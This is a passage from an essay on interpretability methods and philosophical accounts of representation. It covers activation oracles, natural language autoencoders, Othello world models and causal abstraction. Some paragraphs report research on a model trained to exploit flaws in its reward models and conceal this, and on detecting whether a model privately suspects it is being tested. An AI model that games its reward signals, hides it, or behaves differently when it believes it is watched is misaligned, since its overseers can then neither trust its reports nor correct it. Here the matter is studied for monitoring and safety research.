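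One response is to study the parts the network itself computes with. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata complains that researchers who start from a list of hypothesised features usually end up ignoring the original network. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks they misread that evidence. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the classifier the famous examples came from, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

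If this holds up widely, researchers will less often have to wonder whether the features they study are artifacts of a second network. A neuron's output goes directly into the next layer's calculations, whereas an entry in a sparse autoencoder is only a proposed way to divide up an activation. But a researcher who can easily interpret a neuron has still learned mainly what activates it. She has to look at its outgoing weights to see how the network uses it.

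### Probes that answer in sentences

Some newer tools use a language model to describe activations in ordinary language, and can be thought of as extremely flexible probes. A linear probe can only estimate how strongly a property is present, whereas a language model has billions of weights, extensive knowledge of the world, and the ability to write any sentence. If a probe with one hidden layer can memorise random tags, a language model can supply far more of its description itself, without reading it from the activations.

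Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. The oracle starts as a copy of the target. A researcher runs the target on some text, takes one or more of its activations, and writes the oracle a question with a placeholder for each of them, such as "Is this positive sentiment?" If **h** is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and **v** is the activation under study, the oracle continues with

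**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ · **v**/‖**v**‖,

where the double bars mean length. In other words, the researchers stretch or shrink **v** to the length of **h** and add it on, so that activations from different layers arrive at a comparable size.

The oracle learned to read the activations it receives by training on about a million examples. In some, the target had instructions to behave in a certain way, perhaps like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about those instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 words or pieces of words that came just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

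That last exercise rewards the oracle for recovering text, which makes its later answers hard to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. This is called *text inversion*. If the text says "I'm late for my shift at the hospital" and the oracle reports that the user is a nurse, the activation may have held only the words, and the oracle may have inferred the occupation from them.

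*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, even without access to the target model's internal states, a describing model can do well on a task commonly used to evaluate these methods. The descriptions also often reflected the describing model's knowledge of the world more than the target's.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracles on facts that the text didn't contain. They invented 100 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music, and trained copies of the target on 500 biographies and interviews about each person. They gave a copy only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food. The oracle had learned from the original model, which had never been trained on these texts, so it had no independent source for the answer.

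With the open models, the full training raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35 per cent. So the oracles extracted something that was in neither the text nor their own memories, but most of their answers were wrong. This may be partly because the targets had not encoded the facts very robustly. They answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

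Another test used 20 models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looks at activations. Although this is a large improvement, the oracle was still usually wrong. A researcher could not tell this from its tone, because it was not trained to express uncertainty and often answers when it has little evidence.

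### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Asking an oracle whether the user is Russian already suggests an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two language models that need no questions. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. As in a sparse autoencoder, information has to pass through a narrow middle stage, which here is text.

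Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation, and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer. The researchers score the pair by

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

The evaluated natural language autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is the score for guessing the mean activation every time and 1 is the score for perfect reconstruction.

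The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the score rose while the descriptions degenerated into nonsense. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. These summaries were guesses about a network's internal states, because the researchers asked Opus to say what a language model must be "thinking about" where a text breaks off. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt steers Opus toward certain answers and introduces biases they have not studied carefully. The descriptions kept the style of the summaries throughout later training, and may have kept some of their assumptions.

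The researchers also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the reconstructor did only slightly worse. It therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

But many of the descriptions contained false claims. The researchers had another model pick out claims that they could check against the text the target had been reading. False claims did not become rarer as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details. For instance, one description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

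Such a mistake can even help the reconstructor. The name of a Korean chronicle indicates that the passage is about Korean history, which is most of the information required for the reconstruction. Consistent with this, deleting false claims related to the passage harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, though deleting true claims harmed it more than deleting false ones. These differences were clear only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak test of any single claim. The researchers also put more trust in claims that recur at several neighbouring positions in the text, because such claims are true more often.

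Even perfect reconstruction would not show what the network uses. In the two-number network from earlier, the next layer responds only to cars, and the activation for a dog beside a car is (2.0, 1.0). A description of only the car lets the reconstructor rebuild (0.8, −0.6), with a squared error of 4, while a description of only the dog lets it rebuild (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 1. The reward is therefore higher for the description of the dog, although the dog has no effect on what the network does next. This is Chughtai and Bushnaq's problem again, since reconstruction rewards a description for covering whatever is large in the activations, whether or not later layers use it.

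### What the network held and what the describer inferred

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that a verbalizer could make its own inferences and describe something the activation does not contain. They suspect it is less able to do this than a model that rereads the whole conversation, because it receives one activation at a time. That is plausible, but a single activation can carry a lot of text, and the descriptions sometimes reproduce whole sentences of that text word for word.

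The best evidence that a description reflects the network comes from cases where the text alone gives little reason for that description. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation the user mentioned vodka, but the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before that, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations in five languages, the descriptions kept mentioning the language that the model would later switch to, and hardly ever any other foreign language. A verbalizer that only interpreted the text would have had to guess the right language five times. The researchers guessed that some training examples had paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples.

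Another experiment is harder to interpret. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed flaws in the models that score answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a natural language autoencoder to this model, the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the autoencoder's own training data never mentioned it. But they had built the autoencoder from a copy of the same model, so the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, could have drawn on information about the study already in its own weights.

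The verbalizer's own knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned particular flaws but did not bring up the idea of flawed scoring models. The descriptions therefore depended partly on which activations the verbalizer received. Still, the invented biographies are a cleaner test, because the oracle came from a model that had not been trained on the facts. To test whether a description comes from the target, it is better, where possible, to use a describer without prior knowledge of the answer.

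Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is taking a test when it doesn't say so. They sampled 50 positions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description treated the situation as a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests, the rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same every time.

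One would expect these results if Opus privately suspected a test. But one would also expect them if the activations carried the wording of the prompts and the verbalizer recognised that wording as typical of tests, because the rewriting removed the wording too. The researchers also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. In those sessions the descriptions seem to reflect the topic rather than a suspicion on Opus's part. This does not show that the other cases are mistakes. One could test between the two explanations by giving a similar model only the text of the transcripts and checking whether it flags the same ones. If it did, the descriptions would be poor evidence that Opus had concluded anything for itself.

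Anthropic already relies on such tools to some extent. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety work that should bring benefits within about 18 months. The team has had more success turning activations into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on this method in production. The team does not yet think these tools are reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

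For monitoring, it may not matter much whether the network or the describer drew the inference. If descriptions mention a cover-up more often when a model is covering something up, staff can use them to choose which transcripts to read. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help with investigations, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful. In an investigation, the source of the inference matters a great deal, because a describer that fills in a likely motive could persuade investigators that the model had that motive.

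## Whether changing a state shows what it stands for

When a tool describes activations in words, it is hard to tell how much of the description comes from the network. Changing an activation and letting the network continue avoids this problem, because the network itself produces the output. If the output changes just as it would have if the input had contained a dog, the changed activation may stand for a dog. The best-known test of this idea uses a network trained on the board game Othello.

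### The Othello board

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The model received each game as a list of moves such as "E3" and had to predict the next one. It was not given the rules, the colours or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memorising games does not explain this result, because when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained the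 network again, its error rate on games it had not seen was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time on the trained network, not much better than the 27 per cent or so on an untrained one. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent on the trained network but about 25 per cent on the untrained one, so training had made the board much easier to read.

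To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose it is Black's turn, C3 is black, D3 is white, and B3 and E3 are empty. Black may play E3 because this traps D3. If C3 were white, E3 would be legal only if it trapped discs in another direction. The researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a changed disc, such as a white one on C3. Later layers partly undid a change made in a single layer, so the researchers repeated it in five successive layers.

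If the altered board allowed ten legal moves, the test compared those ten with the network's top ten predictions. Each legal move the network missed and each illegal move it included counted as an error. Measured against the altered board, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

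### Mine and yours

Linear probes had done badly because they were trained to detect the wrong property, the colour of each Othello disc. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead tested for whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. Colour is therefore an "exclusive or" of whose turn it is and whose disc it is, and a network can represent both facts linearly without representing colour linearly. Linear probes for black, white and empty were right at most 75 per cent of the time, while those for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 per cent.

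Nanda and colleagues changed a disc just by adding a fixed vector at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. The same "mine" vector makes a disc count as black on Black's turn and as white on White's, whereas a vector that stood for black would make it black on both. So an intervention can rule out some accounts of what a state stands for, even ones that seem natural. Nanda and colleagues draw a similar lesson about probes, warning researchers against "projecting our preconceptions".

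Later work has mostly supported these findings. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the tests to several other language models, and Chawla, Hall and Lovato cite that paper in *MetaOthello* (2026) as evidence that the result does not depend on one architecture. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves.

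Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the whole board. It may be using a shortcut, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game. Changing the encoded board late in the game still worked, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. An intervention can therefore show that a state can affect the output without showing that the output normally depends on that state alone.

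### The board, the legal moves or the sequence so far

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, dispute that such a network has learned the board. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small number of move sequences with these labels, and checked how it labelled other sequences. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that generalised by board would give the same label to sequences that led to the same board, and often different labels to sequences that led to different boards. This network tended to generalise by the set of legal next moves instead. When they trained it further to report the board, it often got only enough of the board right to determine the legal moves.

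The way the vectors work fits badly with the idea that the state stands for the legal moves. Adding the vector for "C3 is mine" makes E3 legal in one position and some other square legal in another, depending on the surrounding discs. A vector that stood for a set of legal moves would favour the same moves in every position. Vafa and colleagues' result may partly reflect the last layers, which have to produce the legal moves and are the easiest for further training to draw on.

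On a narrower version of the proposal, the state stands for only those facts about the board that affect which moves are legal. The interventions cannot rule this out, because the researchers scored them by legal moves. If a disc makes no difference to any legal move, an experimenter could change it to the wrong colour without affecting her score.

The state might also stand for the sequence of moves so far, since the moves determine the board. For empty squares, the two descriptions are nearly the same, because a square outside the centre is empty exactly when nobody has played there. Nanda and colleagues found that the direction for "A4 is empty" points almost opposite to the trace that the move A4 leaves in the first layer. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite.

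Chawla and colleagues' variants of Othello help to show whether the state stands for the board or the sequence of moves. In one, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, so a square can be empty after someone has played there. Linear probes could still identify the empty squares, so in this variant "empty" cannot just mean "not yet played". Li and colleagues altered an activation to fit a board that no legal game could produce. There was no legal sequence for the altered activation to stand for, but the network still predicted the right moves for that board, which also counts against the sequence.

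Saying that a state stands for "the board" can also be incomplete. In another variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. Many sequences of moves are legal under both these rules and the normal ones but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of the two games and found that it kept track of both boards while both games remained possible. It used mostly the same encoding for both, with separate information mainly for squares where the boards were likely to differ. The researchers could make the network favour either game's moves by changing a small group of components in its middle layers. Until a move is legal in only one of the games, the sequence does not determine which board the network ought to be tracking.

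### Swapping states between runs

Causal abstraction is a more general way to test what a network computes with its states. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm whose variables she understands, and then checks whether changes to the network have the same effects as corresponding changes to the algorithm. She needs a map τ from the network's states to the values of the variables, and a second map ω from changes in the network to changes in the algorithm. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the two systems correspond if

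τ(the network's run with change *i*) = the algorithm's run with change ω(*i*)

for every change *i* that the test allows. It then makes no difference whether she changes the network and translates the result, or translates the change and makes it in the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually take the new value from another run of the same network, so that each test swaps part of one run's state into another.

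Suppose the task is to look at two shapes and two faces and answer "match" if both pairs are alike or both are unlike. One algorithm sets *a* to 0 if the shapes are the same and 1 if they differ, sets *b* in the same way for the faces, and answers "match" when *a* = *b*. Suppose the network has a layer of two units that output *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and that it answers "match" when the second output is zero.

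| Run | *a* | *b* | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input: two circles, two smiling faces | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | match |
| Second input: a circle and a square, a smile and a frown | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | match |
| First input, with *a* from the second | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | no match |

To make the swap, the researcher has to find *a* in the activations, where it is half the sum of the two numbers and *b* is half their difference. She takes *a* = 1 from the second run and *b* = 0 from the first, and converts the pair back into the activation (1, 1). The network then answers "no match", as the algorithm predicts, although it answered "match" on both original inputs. Copying a single unit from the second run would not have worked. Copying the first unit gives (2, 0) and copying the second gives (0, 0), and the network answers "match" in both cases.

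Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network trained on a similar task behaved much like this example. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports that no grouping of the network's individual units fitted the algorithm, but a rotation of one layer's activations did.

A network can get a perfect score for more than one algorithm. The example network also passes every swap for an algorithm that computes the single number *a* − *b* and has no separate variable for the shapes. So the test does not show whether the layer stands for "the shapes differ" or only for how the two comparisons relate.

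### Maps that fit any algorithm

The test becomes much weaker if the researcher may use any map she likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will then match any algorithm for a task to any network, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
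3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough parts, in the right order, to correspond to the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables. Since every input produces a different activation, the map can match each activation to its input and to the value each variable should have for that input. After a swap, the map can output an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The network itself may never have computed the variables.

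Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable, though they accept that the second and third can fail. They show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, if its weights are random and its numbers are not rounded.

Sutter and colleagues went further than their proof in experiments, where they also matched algorithms to networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model is given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and the correct answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. They used Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the larger models learned the task, but a sufficiently complex map matched the algorithm to models of every size. It achieved a perfect score even on models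 with random weights.

Hewitt and Liang found that flexible probes could memorise random tags. A flexible map can learn the task in the same way, and the researcher then wrongly attributes what the map learned to the network. Interventions are therefore not automatically better evidence than probes.

### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar difficulty in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science tells us only about the structure of the external world. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains, Newman objected that any collection with the right number of things has any given structure.

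Suppose someone says that three hidden objects stand in a relation that puts them in order. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, she has said only that there are three objects, because anyone can take three objects and write down the pairs (first, second), (second, third) and (first, third).

An arbitrary map does for a network what the list does for the hidden objects. Sutter and colleagues' second and fourth conditions correspond to Newman's "right number", since they ensure that there are enough different states for the map. Their result is stronger in one respect. Newman's relation need not cause anything, but they show that trivial matches are possible even when a swap must make the network produce the algorithm's answer.

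One reply to Newman is to count only natural or causally significant relations. The philosopher William Demopoulos answered that a theory can make significant claims about unnatural relations too. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, replies that Newman's objection does not show that structural claims are uninformative. His reply is more convincing when a structural claim restricts which relations count. We learn almost nothing from being told that *some* list puts three objects in order, but if we are told that their weights put them in order, we learn that no two weigh the same.

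### Restricting the map

Interpretability researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as the half-sum and half-difference in the example. This restriction has some justification, because a layer's calculations usually begin with weighted sums of the numbers it receives. It also gave more sensible results in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. For the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score followed the model's own performance fairly closely during training, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start.

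Linearity is still only a rough guide. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. Whether a code counts as linear can also depend on which property the researcher has in mind. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron encodes distance non-linearly, but it linearly encodes squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them towards allowing only linear maps in the setting they studied, but they cannot formally justify this restriction. In some cases the linear map scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

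A better restriction may be that the map has to work in cases the researcher did not use to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps for the mango task on new names, the scores were low. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that a map found this way would work on new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that even an arbitrary map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets a researcher control the network's output. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs.

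Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer as well as its output. This excludes an algorithm that produces the same outputs through different intermediate steps. But to compare an activation with a step of an algorithm, a researcher needs a map from one to the other, and she still has to decide which maps to allow.

The Othello results hold up well under these restrictions. Nanda and colleagues used linear probes and fixed vectors, and the same kind of probe was at most 37 per cent accurate on an untrained network. Li and colleagues used a more flexible probe, but their interventions also worked on boards unlike any in the training games. The information about the board was therefore very probably in the network's state, and not only in the map.

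### What a successful intervention leaves open

Restricting the map does not settle which squares the states stand for. The starting position and rules of Othello stay the same if someone rotates the board 180 degrees. If a researcher read every move from the opposite side, taking A1 for H8 and so on, her probes would be just as accurate and her interventions just as successful, but she would assign each state to the wrong square. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* describes a milder reading of Newman that fits this case. On that reading, knowing a structure tells us how things are related but not which things they are.

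Chawla and colleagues created a similar situation inside one network. They trained it on Othello and on a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions for the two boards seemed unrelated at first, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. After a suitable rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. When the network was given moves from ordinary Othello, applying a single rotation to its activations at almost any layer produced nearly perfect predictions for the scrambled game. The two boards had the same structure but differed in which square each move name referred to.

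That correspondence comes from outside the activations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) includes it among the "bridge principles" that connect the network to the game, along with the rule for updating the board after each move. Someone who thinks training gives states their functions could point out that each move did belong to a particular square in the program that generated the games. Egan could reply that the names of the squares are part of a gloss, and no further intervention on the network would show which of them is right.

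An intervention shows that the network uses a state, and use is the most demanding of the three levels at which researchers speak of representation. In the Othello case, it shows that the network's predictions can depend on a disc's colour through a particular state, which makes the colour available to later layers. This is enough for "making present" in the weaker sense, which requires no conscious subject.

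Changing a state and predicting the effect is not enough to show that the state stands for something, because a key would pass a similar test. A locksmith can copy a cut from one key onto another and predict that the altered key will open a third lock, but this does not make the cut a sign of anything. When a researcher adds a direction labelled "deception" to a language model's internal state and its answers become deceptive, there is the same reason to doubt that the direction stands for deception.

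The Othello state more plausibly stands for something than the key does, because there is a board it can match or fail to match. After an intervention, the state no longer matches the moves in the game. The experimenter caused this apparent mistake, and the later layers still predicted the right moves for the board they received.

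## Whether a state can be wrong or concern something absent

A state that stands for something should be able to be wrong without an experimenter's intervention. For example, a weathercock with a rusty pivot may point west in a south wind, misrepresenting the wind's direction. By contrast, a key that doesn't fit a lock is useless for that lock but not false. For this reason, many philosophers treat the possibility of error as a mark of standing for something.

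Another mark of representation is that a state can concern something absent. While a dog is in front of a camera, its effects on a network may fully explain how the network responds to it. In one of Andy Clark's examples, someone on holiday in Rome counts the windows of her New York apartment. The windows aren't affecting her, so something else must stand in for them.

We have more reason to say that a state stands for something when it concerns a particular absent thing and can be mistaken about it, as the person in Rome is if she forgets the bathroom window. Absence alone does not separate the two meanings of "represent", because the room in von Glasersfeld's dream is absent too.

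### The second chessboard

The philosopher Rick Grush defines representation by the absence of the thing represented. According to *Representation 1*, a set of lecture slides from the University of California, San Diego, he distinguishes presentations from representations. A presentation carries information about a thing while connected to it. A representation is a model that a system uses *off-line*, in place of the thing, to find out what an action would lead to without taking it. Grush illustrates this with two chessboards. A player uses one to track the actual game, moving a piece on it whenever a piece moves in the game. She uses the other to try out moves, and losing her queen on it doesn't affect the game.

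Grush's "presentation" requires current contact with something, so it is narrower than presence in Arnauld's sense or Kant's *Vorstellung*, which do not. Grush would call imagining an absent friend a representation, though it would count as a "presentation" in Pluhar's translation of Kant.

Grush (2004), in *The emulation theory of representation*, proposes that the brain contains models of the body and its surroundings. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to these models, which predict the resulting sensory signals. The prediction can arrive before the signals do, which helps to control fast movements. The brain can also run the models while the body stays still, and Grush thinks this is what happens when people imagine moving.

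He borrows much of the detail from the Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to estimate something from noisy measurements. In the simplest case,

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction),

where *K* is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable the measurement is. Suppose a hand is 10 cm from the edge of a table and the brain commands it to move 5 cm further. The prediction is 15 cm. If the eyes report 17 cm and *K* is 0.5, the new estimate is 16 cm. With *K* at 1 it would be 17 cm, because the estimate would simply follow the eyes. With *K* at 0 it would stay at 15 cm whatever the eyes reported.

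A state determined entirely by input from the eyes is a presentation, and one that ignores that input is running off-line. But *K* can take any value in between, so it is hard to see where to draw the line. The slides suggest that representations might be presentations that a system has taken off-line. This would also help with a problem for Grush, who holds that only the way a system uses a model connects it to its target. The arrangement of pieces on the second chessboard might occur in thousands of games, but if the player copied it from the first board, it is clear which game she is thinking about.

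### Detectors and stand-ins

The philosopher John Haugeland's essay *Representational Genera* (1991) gives a similar reason for expecting some systems to represent. A plant that turns its leaves to follow the sun doesn't need to represent the sun, because the sun itself can guide the leaves. If a system has to adjust its behaviour to something that isn't always there to guide it, it needs something else to stand in for that thing.

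William Ramsey used the idea of a stand-in to argue that much of what brain researchers and network modellers call representation is not representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, compares this to a physiologist saying that kidneys use representations to filter blood. We would ask what the word adds to the usual account of how kidneys work. Ramsey asks the same about detectors, which are states that reliably respond to something. We can understand how an infrared sensor turns on a tap when hands come near, or how a handle turns it on when somebody twists it, without supposing that either is a sign of anything.

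Ramsey did not think Dretske's appeal to function helps. Suppose someone plants a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench at noon. She chooses the spot because the shadow depends on the position of the sun, but the shadow's job is to keep the bench cool, not to indicate where the sun is.

Ramsey accepted internal maps and models as representations, even in very simple machines. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which keeps the car on an S-shaped road. Ramsey held that the groove stands in for the road because it has the same shape as the road and that shape guides the car.

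Morgan replies that there is no real difference between detectors and models of this kind. The length of a shadow varies with the height of the sun, so the possible lengths mirror the possible heights, much as the groove mirrors the road. One could exclude the shadow by requiring that a system use the match to deal with the thing it matches, but Dretske had already required this of detectors.

Using a state while the thing it concerns is absent does not separate them either. *Lavatera cretica*, a species of mallow, turns its leaves overnight to face where the sun will rise, and can keep doing so for several days in the dark. By Haugeland's standard, something in this plant stands in for the sun. Morgan accepts that the plant's internal clock is a representation in this thin sense, but denies that it is the kind that explains memory or planning.

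This is a good objection to Ramsey's dividing line, but it doesn't show which side detectors belong on. If the tap's sensor and the toy car's groove are alike, one could as easily conclude that neither represents anything as that both do.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend a stricter set of conditions. A state must share the structure of what it represents, guide behaviour through this match, and be usable off-line. The system must also be able to detect when the match is poor, as a rat does when its internal map leads it to a dead end and it corrects the map. Lee and Calder concede, at least for the sake of argument, that some elaborate detectors could meet all four conditions. One of their replies is that the difference between detectors and maps may be a matter of degree.

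The last condition is useful because an apparent error may depend only on how an observer reads the state. The lecture slides discuss James Watt's governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning arms rise and close a valve. The arms lag behind the engine, and the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that their angle therefore doesn't represent the engine's speed. One reply is that the lag is an error, and representations should be able to misrepresent. But an equation gives the exact speed from the angle, how fast the angle is changing, and how fast that change is itself changing. If we read the speed from all three, the lag is no longer an error.

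We have some reason to prefer the first reading here, because the valve's position depends only on the angle. We can likewise ask which reading of a network's state fits how its later layers use that state.

### A model that loses count

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. A language model that continues such a text has to predict the line breaks, although it receives each word or piece of a word as a number that doesn't indicate how many letters it has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude Haiku 3.5 does this by keeping a count of the characters in the current line, comparing it with the width of earlier lines, and then checking whether the next word will fit.

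Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation. Ten features, each active for a range of counts such as 35 to 55, divide the curve into overlapping stretches.

A curve is a good compromise because it can bend back and forth through a few dimensions, leaving room between neighbouring counts without any activation becoming very large. If the counts lay along a straight line, far enough apart to distinguish, the activation for 150 would have to be far larger than the activation for 1. Giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

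The curve also makes it easier to detect the end of a line. To see why, suppose that each count is a point on a circle, two degrees further round than the count before it, and that line widths lie on the same circle. The model could rotate the current count *i* forward by five steps and measure its alignment with the width *k*. The result would be

cos(2° × (*i* + 5 − *k*)),

which is greatest when *i* = *k* − 5, or five characters before the limit. On a straight line, the model could only multiply the two numbers, and the result would keep rising without a peak near the limit. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found several components that rotate it in this way, each by a different amount.

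They tested this account on a text that had reached 42 characters in a line of about 50. The next word, "aluminum", needed ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. They then subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for a different count. Doing this in only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing those dimensions made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but hardly affected its other predictions.

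The researchers then looked for text that would disturb the count. Certain attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier positions, normally connect each line break with the previous one. In files that list changes to computer code, these heads instead connect the line break with the symbols "@@", after which it may make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the text about aluminium without lengthening the line, the heads responded to it there too, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break.

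Before any insertion, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers tried inserting 180 different pairs of characters, and with most of them a line break was still the most likely prediction. A few pairs lowered its probability sharply, and most of these looked like punctuation from computer code. Pairs that diverted the attention heads more also tended to have larger effects. In another test, the model had to judge which of two lines was shorter, and "@@" misled it there too. Its answers depended on how much text came after the symbols, as if it were measuring from them.

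The model has miscounted if the state stands for the number of characters since the last line break, but not if it stands for the number since the last line break *or* the last "@@". This is the disjunction problem again. What later layers do with the count supports a better reading than either, that the state stands for how much of the line's allowed width the text has used up. This reading explains why starting again at "@@" is useful in a list of code changes, where it may give the right answer, and harmful in a paragraph about aluminium, where it gives the wrong one. If training gives states functions, this reading also makes the error the network's own.

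An experimenter could check this with Harding's test for misrepresentation by inserting "@@", using the substitution described above to restore the true count, and seeing whether the model went back to predicting a line break. If it did, the miscount very probably caused the mistake. If it didn't, the symbols might have disturbed something else, such as the model's classification of the text as ordinary prose.

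Smaller errors are harder to attribute. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the count, the typical error was about five characters. They took this as a sign that the network's count is imprecise, which fits the broad ranges of the ten features. But if a probe reads 47 when the true count is 42, the error could also come from the probe. It belongs to the network only if the network then treats the line as longer than it is.

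Gurnee and colleagues compare their result with visual illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter, though they do not claim a direct analogy. Someone who suspects such an illusion can measure the line and find that she misjudged its length. The experiment with "@@" doesn't establish that the model can discover its miscount, so whether the count meets Lee and Calder's fourth condition remains open.

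### A familiar name and an invented answer

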